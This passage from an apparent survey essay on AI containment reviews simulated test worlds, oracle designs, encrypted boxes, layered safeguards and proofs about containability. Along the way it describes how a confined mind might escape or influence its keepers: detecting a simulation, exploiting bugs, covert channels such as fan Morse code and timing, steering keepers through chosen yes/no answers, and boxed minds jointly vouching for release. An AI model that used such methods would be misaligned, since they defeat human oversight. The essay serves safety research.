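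The keepers' maintenance of the simulation may also leak information. A commenter on Wood's report, gwern, predicted that a simulation able to grow an AI would need constant data input and meddling, and noted that programs have often detected that they were running inside a simulated computer. Researchers now also test whether AI systems recognise artificial settings.

### Minds inside the physics and minds outside it

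Chalmers described two ways to build a simulated world. In one, the minds run on brains or computers made of the world's own simulated matter. Inhabitants can find their brains, study them and build better ones, so intelligence can grow from generation to generation. Simulating anything like a whole physical world takes enormous computing power, and simulating the microphysics of a brain would strain the keepers' resources far more than other forms of AI. The inhabitants also can never outgrow the speed and capacity of the computer running the simulation. Chalmers listed this limit as a disadvantage but added that it might not be a bad thing, since the keepers could examine early systems without worrying about an intelligence explosion.

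The other design gives the world a simple physics and runs the minds as separate processes, much as video games do, which takes far less computation. But inhabitants who examined their own bodies would presumably find no brains there, and Chalmers expected them to become Cartesian dualists, who believe that mind and body are separate. The philosopher Richard Brown pointed out in the symposium that the same would be true of inhabitants with no consciousness. Chalmers agreed and suggested the name "process dualism", since the world contains two distinct sorts of process. Such minds could not easily improve themselves. They might build computers in their world and design AI on those, but they would then face the same limits as in the first design. Otherwise the keepers would have to give them special access to monitor and reprogram their own thinking.

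This difficulty appeals to keepers who want no intelligence explosion, since they can prevent self-improvement simply by withholding that access. But the design has a very large quirk, because people who find nothing in their heads to explain their behaviour have good evidence that their physics is incomplete. They need not conclude that programmers exist, and human dualists generally attribute the mind to a soul, but an AI++ would be less likely to settle for that explanation. The design that takes more computation conceals its makers better, because a brain made of the simulated world's ordinary matter gives no sign that anything is missing.

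### Cannell's test worlds

Cannell chose separate minds deliberately. His proposal is for minds of about human level, perhaps slightly above in some respects, and not for holding an AI++. It is meant to test whether a given design produces minds that help others when they have the power not to. He called the test world a "simbox", short for simulation sandbox. The simplest would be a text adventure run by a language model, later ones might resemble the game *Minecraft*, and the most elaborate would be realistic fantasy worlds. Developers would try many designs in simulation and train one final version in our world only after its design had passed. If development takes *N* training runs anyway, Cannell estimated that this approach would add roughly one more.

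The inhabitants would know nothing of our world and would lack even the words for computation and simulation. Cannell argued that a mind's abilities depend mostly on what it has learned. A genius raised in a village around 400 BCE might at best become a Plato, and would more likely become a farmer. Magic would replace technology, giving the inhabitants hard puzzles to solve, and powerful spells could stand in for nuclear weapons. Most agents would live and die in the simulation. If an agent promised little benefit for its risk, at most a few bits of information, such as a score, would leave the simulation. Panels of human judges would score the agents for altruism, but the agents would never be told their scores, so they could not learn to please the judges.

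Cannell worried more about simulated agents' religious beliefs than about their escape. Agents who believe that life is a test with a reward in the afterlife have a selfish reason to behave well, so their judges can no longer tell what they are really like. He proposed designing belief systems without divine judgement, or with judgement by arbitrary rules that have little to do with altruism. He found human history discouraging because belief in an afterlife with some form of judgement has appeared repeatedly, but he took some hope from Greek philosophy and Confucianism.

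A review of Cannell's proposal, *LOVE in a simbox* (2022), treats this worry as a sign that he expected AIs to resemble humans too closely. It adds that Abrahamic religions may develop only in populations so large that simulating them would be too expensive. These are fair points about religion, but even a solitary agent that has never heard of a god can wonder whether someone is watching. Cannell acknowledged that developers could inspect the agents' minds to settle the matter, but he feared that doing so for every important decision would be too expensive.

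The reviewer's main concern was that a simulated world realistic enough to test a mind may be too realistic to confine it. A small village is probably enough to expose many kinds of psychopathy, but showing how a mind treats outsiders takes a larger society. In a world with few resources, a mind might be less ambitious than it would be in ours. If resources seem unlimited, the mind may try to build a planet-sized computer, which the simulation could not run. That failure would give the mind a strong clue that it was in a simulation. The reviewer was fairly confident that researchers could prevent escapes if that were their top priority, but moderately worried about what would happen when they traded off containment against other goals.

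In the discussion under *LOVE in a simbox*, Cannell replied that nobody could build such a computer in his worlds, because minds there are separate from matter and matter does not support computation. He also expected large populations to need little extra computing power, since training many agents together is the efficient way to use present hardware. The reviewer remained sceptical about the populations. Another commenter objected that an AI much better at programming than humans might fit far more intelligence into the same hardware. This objection matters much more in a world with computers than in one where the inhabitants have nothing to program and no access to their own minds.

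Excluding computers from the simulated world weakens the test, because the designers cannot observe what a mind will do when it first gets hold of one. The reviewer put the chance at under 1 percent that an AI would fail to improve itself explosively inside the simbox and then succeed outside. But the reviewer had not accounted for Cannell's physics deliberately ruling out computation, which makes this outcome look much more likely than 1 percent. Magic might serve as a substitute, if the designers can invent a kind that would tempt a mind as computers would and is still safe to include.

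The developers also do not release the mind that passes the test. They reuse its design and train a new mind on knowledge of our world. They need to know whether a design that learned kindness in a simulated fantasy world would learn it again when trained on the internet, and the simulation can only suggest an answer.

Cannell's worlds would also contain many traces of the humans who made them. Human writers would create them with the help of language models, the simulation would generate landscapes and characters from their texts, and human avatars might guide early training as "divine intervention". In the simplest version, the language model is the world. Developers train such models on human writing, so an agent that explored one for long enough could learn a good deal about the people Chalmers wanted to keep hidden. The leading AI systems of 2026 were themselves trained on such writing.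 Keepers who wanted a mind ignorant of humans would have to train a new one, because they could not expect a simulated world to make one of these systems forget what it had learned.

### Escaping from a simulation

Yampolskiy's *Hacking the Simulation* examines whether we could escape from a simulation if we lived in one, without addressing whether we do. He argued that because containment research finds AI impossible to contain in the long term, we should be able to escape too, at least with the help of a superintelligent AI. By contraposition, if nobody can escape from our world, then people can contain AI, which he called an important theoretical result for AI safety.

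The inference is weak because research on containment concerns human keepers, whereas the makers of our universe, if there are any, might be as far beyond our best AI as Chalmers's AI++ is beyond us. Their success in confining us would not show that we could confine anything, or how to do it. An AI that escaped our confinement might still be unable to escape theirs. The lack of any known escape so far is also poor evidence, because no superhuman mind is known to have tried. And since Yampolskiy's premise comes from arguments about confinement, many of them similar to Chalmers's, his conclusion cannot independently support those arguments.

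His survey of escape methods is more useful to keepers than the inference. He described escape in stages: the inhabitants suspect that their world is simulated, find a flaw they can exploit, use it to learn about the outside, contact the simulators and transfer themselves out. Almost all the examples he found in the literature involve help from someone outside, which he considered the easiest route. But he thought it would be particularly difficult for us, because we know nothing of social life outside, have no device for communicating with it and probably don't know the language. Keepers who minimise a confined mind's input are trying to put it in the same position.

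Escape without help depends on flaws in the software, and Yampolskiy observed that most known software has some. His standard example resembles the bugs in *Super Mario Brothers*. In a later game, *Super Mario World*, players found moves that let them run any code they liked. But the players could study the game and the console from outside, while a character who knew only the inside of the game would have had to discover the same moves without that knowledge. Escape would be harder still for a mind in a world with very simple physics and carefully checked code.

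Yampolskiy also pointed out that a simulation's security depends on its purpose. Makers of a prison or a testing ground would probably include several layers of protection, while makers of entertainment would not bother. This matters for Cannell's suggestion that his test worlds could overlap with games. Cannell saw little risk in letting the public watch these worlds like television, but more in letting players take part, since players have motives of their own. Watching may be riskier than this suggests, because a large audience contains many more people who might sympathise with an inhabitant and campaign for its release.

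### The moral objection

Some people objected to the plan on the inhabitants' behalf. Martin Budden, commenting on Wood's report in 2009, found caging intelligence repugnant, "no matter how gilded the cage". He was especially shocked by a suggestion, which he attributed to Chalmers, that keepers would "terminate undesirable intelligences". In his paper a year later, Chalmers wrote that switching off the simulation might be out of the question, because if the inhabitants are conscious "this would be a form of genocide".

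Some philosophers hold that only biological systems can be conscious. On their view, keepers who switch off a simulation kill no one who can feel anything. Chalmers holds that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. On his view, a simulated mind organised in the right way is probably conscious, so he has a strong reason not to delete it.

He proposed leaving undesirable systems in isolation and slowing the simulation's clock while the keepers worked on other systems in other simulated worlds. The inhabitants would probably not notice. In his exchange with Hutter, Chalmers granted that people inside might be unable to detect a uniform speed-up, and the same should hold for a slowdown. The remedy is humane as long as someone eventually speeds the clock up again. If the keepers slow a world to a millionth of its normal speed, its inhabitants experience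 53 minutes for every century outside. If the keepers then lose interest or run out of money, the inhabitants have lost almost as much as if someone had deleted them on the first day.

Cannell preferred to archive minds and revive them later. He estimated that storing one mind would take about 10 terabytes, which then cost roughly $100 a year. He expected that running a mind would eventually take only about 10 watts, or about $10 of electricity a year, so an economy of the present size could support 100 billion of them. These figures assume computers as efficient as the brain. If he is even roughly right, cost is a weak reason to delete minds. Archived minds would still depend on their keepers' promise, which they could not enforce.

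Confinement itself may be less of a wrong than Budden supposed. Chalmers later argued, in defence of his book *Reality+*, that life in a simulation can be roughly as good as life outside one. If so, keepers do not harm a mind merely by giving it a simulated world, though they may well harm it by what they do to it there. Cannell's most demanding tests end with one agent powerful enough to save its world or destroy it, and some will presumably destroy it. He suggested that designers might avoid or fake some of the pain. He also suggested copying out all the other inhabitants at the end, including the dead, and letting them choose which of the resulting worlds to live in.

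Yampolskiy took a harder line, writing that a simulation run as an experiment on conscious beings is unethical and that its subjects should be able to withdraw. But people can consent to an experiment or withdraw from it only if they know about it, and telling the inhabitants would leak the information the keepers most need to keep from them. Cannell's choice of worlds comes closest to a compromise because it consults the inhabitants after the test, though most of the harm has happened by then.

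Budden also made the practical objection that a mind raised in a sealed world would probably regard people as its jailers, whereas one that grew up among them might see them as rather dim parents and have some affection for them. In the symposium, Robin Hanson likewise compared conflict between people and machines to conflict between generations, and recommended familiar remedies such as contracts under which the old pay the young to preserve certain loyalties. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer an AI+, or that it would have much reason to respect their laws. He replied that everything would depend on its values, which the keepers of a simulated world are trying to find out.

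The keepers must also decide what to do with a mind that passes the test. In his symposium paper, which restated Lampson's problem for AI, Yampolskiy argued that they should never release it, even if they had reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because he thought someone would probably build an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and it would be better if the first one were benign. A benign mind would have a further reason to object to permanent confinement, since no test result could have freed it.

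## Designs that restrict what the mind can say and learn

Keepers who want answers about our world have to let the mind learn about it, so they must rely on restricting what it can say. Vinge's prisoner escaped by sending advice that helped its keepers and incidentally freed it. Several designers have tried to prevent this by making the mind's messages too short to contain such advice, or by removing any reason to send it.

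### Safe questions

In his paper on leakproofing, Yampolskiy defined the AI confinement problem as the task of keeping an AI in an environment where it can exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, only with authorisation from the people in charge. In *The AI containment problem*, he suggests an unusual covert channel, in which an AI that controlled its processor's cooling fan could use it to send Morse code.

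His protocol deals mainly with the legitimate channel. He graded communication with the mind by how much information it shares, and he warned keepers against open-ended questions because free-form answers give the mind room for social engineering, which means talking people into breaking their own rules. He proposed that keepers instead ask "safe questions", which have a short list of possible answers and which a person could answer correctly without the mind's help.

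Yampolskiy's example is a scientist with two potential cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and she has no reason to prefer either. If she starts with the wrong one, the cure arrives three years late, so she asks the mind which to try first. Assuming that exactly one of them works and the mind is always right, the answer saves a year and a half on average, because she would have guessed correctly half the time. The answer fits into one bit, which makes it hard for the mind to hide a second message in it. Yampolskiy also wanted a panel of experts to vet each question, and he wanted all contact with the mind to go through simple programs that have no power to release it.

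The protocol addresses Vinge's worry about hidden side effects well. The scientist never receives a design she does not understand, because she develops and tests both cures herself. If the mind lies, she loses three years, which she could also have lost through bad luck.

This design is less convincing as a way to run a superhuman mind for long. Few valuable questions have this form, because somebody has to think of both cures first. Keepers who have received a hundred good answers will be tempted to allow a third option, and later a sentence of explanation. The simple programs that act as guards can't be bribed, but they may still be unsafe, because a clever mind may find inputs that their programmers never considered.

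### Counting the bits

If a mind can choose among *N* answers, its choice carries at most log₂ *N* bits. A choice among 1,000 answers therefore carries at most about ten bits, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. Over 30 days, a mind that gives one yes-or-no answer a day can produce 2³⁰ different sequences, which is more than a billion.

| What the mind may send each day | Bits a day | Bits in 30 days | Possible 30-day sequences |
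|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 30 | about 1.07 billion |
| One of 32 listed answers | 5 | 150 | about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ |
| One of 1,000 listed answers | 9.97 | 299 | 10⁹⁰ |
| A page of plain text | about 16,000 | about 480,000 | a number with some 144,000 digits |

These figures hold only if the mind controls nothing about the answer except its content. If it can say yes or no at any second within an hour, the choice of second adds 11.8 bits (log₂ 3,600) to the answer's one bit. Even with fixed timing, a mind that can decline to answer has three options a day, and 30 days allow about 206 trillion sequences instead of one billion. Keepers therefore need a device that releases every answer at a fixed time and replaces silence with a default answer.

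They also have to control how the answer appears, because displaying text can sometimes run a program. Babcock and colleagues cite an old flaw in xterm, a program that displays text and accepts typed commands. Hostile text could set the xterm window's title to a command, then make xterm enter the title as if the user had typed it.

A mind that can only answer a few multiple-choice questions cannot send a long hidden message. Even a program of 1,000 bytes would take 8,000 yes-or-no answers, or almost 22 years at one a day. Babcock and colleagues say the restriction leaves no room for hidden messages or tricks, but a trick may need much less room than a long message.

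### How a yes-or-no oracle could steer its keepers

An oracle that can say only yes or no might have a goal of its own that requires people to carry out some procedure. Anyone could in principle write this procedure down as a finite string of ones and zeros. The oracle could answer correctly until it had won its keepers' trust, then choose its answers so that they end up carrying out the procedure. If they became suspicious, it could go back to answering correctly and try again later.

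In the crudest version, the keepers extract the string themselves by asking whether the first bit is 1, then whether the second is, and so on. Sensible keepers would have no reason to do this, but a person who wanted a program for seizing power might, and limiting the mind to yes-or-no answers would not stop them.

More worryingly, the oracle could steer its keepers without dictating anything to them. Their possible futures form a tree, in which each yes-or-no question leads to one of two branches and each branch leads to another question. The keepers write all the questions, but the oracle chooses the path by answering them. After 30 questions, it has chosen among about a billion endpoints. The keepers supply the ideas, and the oracle says yes to those that suit it. "Is this line of research worth pursuing?" is an ordinary question, and the answers to 30 like it could decide what a laboratory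 builds. To steer well, the oracle has to predict how its keepers will react, so it needs to know a good deal about them.

An oracle may try to influence people even if it has no wish to escape. If its only aim is to answer correctly as often as possible, it still benefits when people give it more computing power, collect more data for it or ask it easier questions. It may give a less accurate answer now to bring that about.

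A simple calculation shows when limiting the number of bits an oracle can output also limits its influence. Suppose a coin secretly replaces the oracle, and keepers who follow its random yes-or-no answers cause a disaster with probability *p*. For *n* questions, the coin is equally likely to produce any of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of answers. A hostile oracle can pick the worst sequence, which raises the probability of disaster to at most 2ⁿ*p*. If *p* is one in a million, one hostile answer raises it to at most two in a million, but for 30 answers the formula gives a number above 1, so it no longer limits the risk.

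The guarantee depends on the question as well as on the number of bits. It fails for "Should we connect you to the internet?" even with a one-bit answer, because answering by coin flip would release the mind half the time. Yampolskiy's safe questions are much better, since the scientist might have acted on either answer anyway. But a long series of them lets the mind bring about an outcome that random answers would produce only once in a billion times.

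### Fixed lists and forgetting

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined physical, informational and motivational precautions for an oracle. Physical precautions limit what it can do apart from answering, for example by isolating its hardware and letting its keepers shut it down. Informational precautions limit what it knows, as when keepers withhold facts about themselves or wipe its memory after each question. Motivational precautions give it aims that escape would not serve. Physical precautions cannot stop the oracle from persuading people, or from giving answers that subtly change the world until somebody releases it. Keepers who want to use its answers therefore depend heavily on the other two kinds.

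In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turned some of these ideas into two exact designs. They deliberately assumed a worst case in which the oracle is as intelligent as it needs to be, gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and can give at least one output that would eventually lead to its release. Any intelligent oracle in that position will choose that output.

Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can only pick one answer from a list *L* of answers that its keepers have judged safe. If the keepers want more general answers, they can estimate the length *K* of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than *K*. But nobody knows what *K* is, and it presumably falls as the oracle becomes more intelligent or learns more about its readers.

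For a list of companies, the keepers might ask which company's shares will do best over the next week. They read the answer, act on it if they like, wait a week, and pay the oracle

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the rank that the chosen company achieved. With 1,000 companies, the oracle earns 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst, and about 0.9 for the one that came hundredth.

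A fixed list of answers prevents the oracle from inventing one that would free it, but the oracle can still affect what it predicts. If investors trust it, they will buy the shares it names and push up their price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle announces it. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle then decides the outcome instead of predicting it.

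Some questions have no obvious test afterwards. If keepers fund the research project that the oracle recommends, they will not know how well another would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The keepers' judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective, provided the oracle understands them well enough to anticipate it. An oracle that understands its keepers that well can also steer them more easily, so it becomes more important to keep the list it chooses from short.

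The reward must also be *episodic*, meaning that it depends only on the current question, so the oracle gains nothing from what happens after later ones. Otherwise the oracle might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous in combination. Wiping its memory after each answer helps, because an oracle that can't remember its earlier answers will find it harder to continue a plan. But its keepers remember those answers, and their next question may reveal them. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter later built a mathematical model of a boxed agent based on episodic reward.

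Keepers might try to get around a short list of allowed answers by using several oracles. Suppose they are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each oracle picks from 32 safe messages, but together the halves form one of 1,024 combinations, which nobody has checked. If the keepers cannot grade the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can contribute half of a dangerous message, and both benefit if it gets them released. The keepers can prevent this by checking the first half, rewarding the first oracle and shutting it down before they start the second. This design therefore suits questions that break into small parts that people can verify one at a time, and many hard problems do not break up this way.

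### Answers that nobody reads

Keepers could remove an oracle's reason to manipulate them by switching it off before they read its answer. But it would then have no reason to be accurate either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* solves this by occasionally hiding an answer from everyone:

1. The keepers ask for a number *F*, such as a company's share price in three months' time, and the oracle gives its answer *o*.
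2. A random device decides whether anyone will read the answer.
3. In most cases, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and then the keepers read the answer.
4. In a few cases, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call *erasures*, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits three months, compares the answer with the real price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle can receive a nonzero reward only in an erasure, so it answers as if one were about to happen. A suitable reward is −(*F* − *o*)², which penalises large errors heavily. If *m* is the average value that *F* would take when nobody reads the answer, the expected reward in an erasure is −Var(*F*) − (*m* − *o*)². Var(*F*) measures how widely *F* varies, and an unread answer cannot change it, so the oracle does best by answering *m*. It would gain no reward from a message that persuaded its keepers to release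 it, because they would read the message only after the oracle had already received a reward of zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a very small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If no one read a prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. Once people had read a prediction, a company's profit became 70 percent of its original figure plus 60 percent of the prediction. For example, if the network predicted a profit of 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the company earned 7.8.

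The network learned only from erasures, and its error on those fell to zero. It still made errors on the predictions that people read, because it kept forecasting what would happen if nobody read them. Under these rules, the squared error on the read predictions averages about 19 even for a perfectly trained network. An ordinary oracle, rewarded for accuracy when people read its answers, would learn to predict 10.5 for the company that would otherwise have earned 6. That prediction makes itself true, since 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual oracle gives up this kind of influence, so its predictions are wrong when people read them.

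Unlike the low-bandwidth oracle, this design allows long answers, and keepers can ask many questions at once. But an automatic system must be able to score every answer during an erasure. To ask whether a treatment works, keepers must be prepared to run the trial even when they never see the prediction. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle could foresee that they would read the second one's answer, and it would then be predicting a world that an oracle had influenced.

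Training could also be slow. The oracle learns only from answers that go unread, which might be one in a hundred, and some of those take months to score.

A more basic difficulty is that the unread answer works only on a mind that wants the reward its designers chose. A mind that cared about something in the outside world would still have a reason to give a manipulative answer, even if it expected to be switched off before anyone read it. A fixed list of answers restrains a mind regardless of what it wants. Combining the two designs would protect keepers against more kinds of mind than either does alone, but they would have to give up long answers.

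### Running the mind under encryption

Besides giving answers, an oracle might signal through side channels such as its computer's heat and radio waves. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2010) proposed making these signals meaningless by running the mind under *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

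A toy example shows how this is possible. Someone with a secret number *k* can disguise 3 and 4 as 3 + *k* and 4 + *k*. A stranger can add these to get 7 + 2*k* without knowing the originals, and anyone who knows *k* can recover the 7 by subtracting 2*k*. This disguise is far too weak for real use and handles only addition. Real schemes also handle multiplication, and the two operations together are enough to run any program for a given number of steps.

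Christiano imagined a self-improving AI called Hal, which is clever enough to design a friendly AI but is not friendly itself. The keepers encrypt Hal, give it all the information about the world that it wants, and run it on a computer kept away from the secret key. Hal writes the code for a new AI as encrypted output. The keepers then destroy Hal, test the new code for friendliness while it is still encrypted, and decrypt a single bit that tells them whether it passed. If it passed, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only what it sends them; otherwise, they do nothing.

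Encrypting Hal deals with side channels more thoroughly than a metal cage could. If Hal could leave a detectable mark on the world, an observer could use it to tell Hal's encrypted run from a harmless program's, which would amount to breaking the encryption. Encryption also closes the timing channel that troubled Lipner, because an encrypted program always has to take as many steps as its worst case requires. Stopping early would reveal something about its data.

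The secret key remains a weak point. A computer that uses the key may give off faint traces of it, which a powerful AI could perhaps recover. Christiano suggested running the computation that uses the key on a quantum computer, or destroying the key so that only the final message could be revealed.

Readers mostly attacked the friendliness test. One commenter thought it very unlikely that people could verify a finished mind supplied by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. Christiano agreed that the test was the weak point, but replied that Hal could supply a proof along with the code, and that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. People would then have to define "friendly" in formal language, which he admitted might be just as hard.

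The quarantine does not depend on that test. Keepers could use any automatic filter and pose any problem with a single, checkable answer. If a problem has many acceptable solutions, the mind can influence the keepers by choosing which one to send. A problem with 1,000 correct solutions lets it send the same ten bits as a list of 1,000 answers.

The guarantee also depends on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being too hard for any practical computer. Human failure to solve these problems is weaker evidence of their difficulty when the attacker may be a superhuman mind. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that also uses lattices, and another on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. The model worked mostly without human help,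 and each result cost roughly $100,000. Neither attack breaks homomorphic encryption, but both show that AI can find flaws that human specialists have missed. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) describes encryption that needs no such assumption but works only on quantum computers.

Speed is the more immediate obstacle. *FHE can't save us* (2024) puts the slowdown at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times. Christiano gave Hal a couple of hours to think. Under encryption, two hours of work would take 83 days at the lower figure and 228 years at the higher one. A millionfold slowdown would cancel the speed advantage of Vinge's prisoner and leave the keepers with a mind that thinks at human speed on very expensive hardware. The post accepts that breakthroughs in algorithms and chips might reduce the slowdown to between 10 and 100 times, but expects them to come too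 late.

It also warns that whoever holds the key decides whether and when a superintelligence enters the world. Several institutions could share the key, with a minimum number required to agree. They could also divide the computation so that none of them saw all of it, but this would slow an encrypted system by roughly another factor of a hundred. A commenter proposed dividing the computation instead of using homomorphic encryption, and said this would be several orders of magnitude faster. That would make the scheme more practical, but the keepers would have to trust the institutions not to secretly pool what they held.

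Christiano later played down his proposal in a comment under *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption*. He wrote that even a tenfold slowdown would probably be too much, and that he had made the proposal before he was seriously involved in AI safety. He expected widely used AI systems to cause plenty of trouble well before an AI under such tight restrictions could transform anything. To guard against side channels, he preferred ordinary protections at a tiny fraction of the cost.

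### Several barriers at once

If every barrier has a weakness, keepers can try to arrange them so that no single failure releases the mind. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy divide the work into seven subproblems:

- *threat modelling*, or predicting what the mind might want and be able to do
- the trade-off between security and usability
- concrete mechanisms, such as virtual machines and disconnected networks
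- the management of sensitive information
- human factors, including stress, spies and employees who sympathise with the mind
- *tripwires*, which shut the system down when they detect something suspicious
- *graceful degradation*, which means that the system stays secure when one part fails

They planned for failure because every major software-isolation product they examined had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They wanted layers of different kinds, since two copies of the same barrier would share the same flaw, and tripwires in the outer layers to detect a mind that had broken through an inner one. This arrangement can fail if people ignore a tripwire that has given too many false alarms.

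The fourth subproblem is keeping sensitive information from the mind, which conflicts with another part of AI safety. Cautious keepers would withhold books on psychology, salesmanship and computer security. But many researchers want AIs to learn what people value, which requires detailed information about people. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy expect this need to weaken any defence that relies on the mind's ignorance.

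They also distinguish three grades of containment by how much inconvenience developers will accept. *Light containment* suits developers who do not yet think they have a powerful AI and will use only convenient tools, such as firewalls and virtual machines. *Medium containment* adds modest inconvenience, for example specialised hardware, outside supervisors who practise with drills, and measures to stop the AI building up knowledge of its researchers between runs. *Heavy containment* is for a superintelligence, and developers need strong theoretical reasons to believe that it cannot fail. Examples include encrypted computation, a data centre in a very inaccessible place, and a few yes-or-no questions whose answers a program securely shuffles before output. Although heavy containment is the most likely to hold a superhuman mind, developers racing one another would probably reject it because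 whoever adopted it would fall behind.

Turchin's *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021) collects more than 50 such measures and arranges them like the defences of a nuclear power station. The first level is an AI designed to fail safely. The second limits the AI's abilities and monitors it for the moment when it turns against its owners, as detectors in a reactor pick up a surge of neutrons. The third isolates it from the outside world, and the fourth contains last resorts against an AI that has escaped. Turchin emphasised the second level most, because a mind that cannot improve itself may never become able to break the others. He also thought that an AI could not hide its decision to deceive its owners before making it. The decision might therefore be visible for a moment, perhaps only a millisecond, but only to people who could read the AI's thoughts.

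Turchin also recommended rationing questions. If an oracle has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a catastrophic error each time someone uses it, the chance of safely asking 1,000 questions is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. This calculation treats each use as an independent risk, which fits accidental errors better than a mind that waits for its best opportunity. He suggested using the oracle once to write a simpler program that could search for life-extending drugs on its own. That would reduce the number of questions, but software is the kind of answer that a mind trying to escape, like Vinge's prisoner, would most want its keepers to accept.

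He thought that many independent measures could give a fairly high probability of containing a human-level AI for a limited number of uses. They might not be enough for a superintelligence, and he considered failure inevitable in the long run. Yampolskiy called long-term secure confinement unlikely and hoped that his protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy mention Vinge's verdict and agree that containment is not a long-term solution. They see it as a way to test AIs until designers can give them better aims or make them accept correction.

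Armstrong and O'Rourke were more confident, holding that their two designs could stay safe all the way up to superintelligence if keepers made the tasks episodic and took care with multiple oracles. Their verdict is much more favorable than that of *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which rated oracles as not particularly safe. But it assumes that the physical barrier is perfect and that the oracle wants only the reward its designers specify. Yampolskiy and Turchin doubted that keepers could rely on such conditions for long.

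*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes removing the human reader. Several different superintelligences are kept in separate boxes, with no channel to people and no direct channel to one another. Each modifies itself to align its aims with what people want, and the others verify the result. A mind leaves its box only if it has a high reputation and several others with high reputations vouch for it. Negozio argues that the honest minds will form a consistent group, because each can recognise a true claim independently, while minds that cannot confer have no way to coordinate on a lie.

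If no human reads what the minds write, they can't talk their keepers into anything. But minds that can't communicate with each other can still settle on the same obvious choice. If they all want to get out, approving everyone is at least as obvious as telling the truth. Real differences among the minds would make that less likely, but Negozio does not address how to create a diverse set of superintelligences.

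## What has been proved about containment

Vinge called confinement impractical. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argued that total containment is impossible in principle because of a limit on computing that Alan Turing discovered in the 1930s. A Max Planck Society press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, stated the conclusion even more broadly. The theorem is correct, but it is narrower than either title suggests. Other proofs are more encouraging for anyone trying to confine an AI. One shows that a real operating system can keep programs apart however clever they are, and another shows that a certain boxed agent would eventually have no reason to seek power outside its box. All these results depend heavily on their assumptions.

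### The argument from the halting problem

Turing proved that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker always answered correctly. Anyone could then write a contrary program that takes a program's code, uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own code, and does the opposite. When the contrary program runs on its own code, it stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. A yes-or-no problem is *undecidable* if no program can answer every case correctly in finite time.

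Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one whose program *R* takes in the state of the world, *D*, and acts on the world according to the result. *R* must also be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. They call the machine *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that running *R* on *D* will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a function, Harm(*R*, *D*), that gives the right answer in every case. Their proof that no such function exists uses a program called HaltHarm:

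1. HaltHarm takes any program *T* and any input *I*, and runs *T* on *I*. This harms nobody, because *T* has no contact with the outside world.
2. If *T* stops, HaltHarm carries out HarmHumans(), an instruction that harms people.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
4. Anyone with a working Harm function could apply it to HaltHarm and so solve the halting problem, which Turing proved to be impossible.

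The extension to superintelligence assumes that *R* can simulate any program, that *D* includes every possible input, and that the language of *R* contains at least one explicit instruction for harming people. The conclusion is that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

The theorem's definition of "containable" excludes Lampson's total isolation, which blocks harmless actions as well as harmful ones, so the theorem leaves open whether people can lock a machine in. It rules out an inspector who could examine any program and its input in advance and approve exactly the harmless ones. The proof itself assumes that confinement is possible, since its first step requires an arbitrary program to run in isolation without hurting anyone.

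### One program or all of them

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers want to know about a particular program rather than every possible one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI at all, had already noted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

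Choosing one particular program is not enough to escape the theorem. HaltHarm is a single program only a few lines long, and no algorithm can tell for every input whether it will do harm. But nobody has to build a machine that resembles HaltHarm. CSER argues that engineers could design even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs as subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. Even a computer that can run any program is harmless in this model if it has no instruction that affects the outside.

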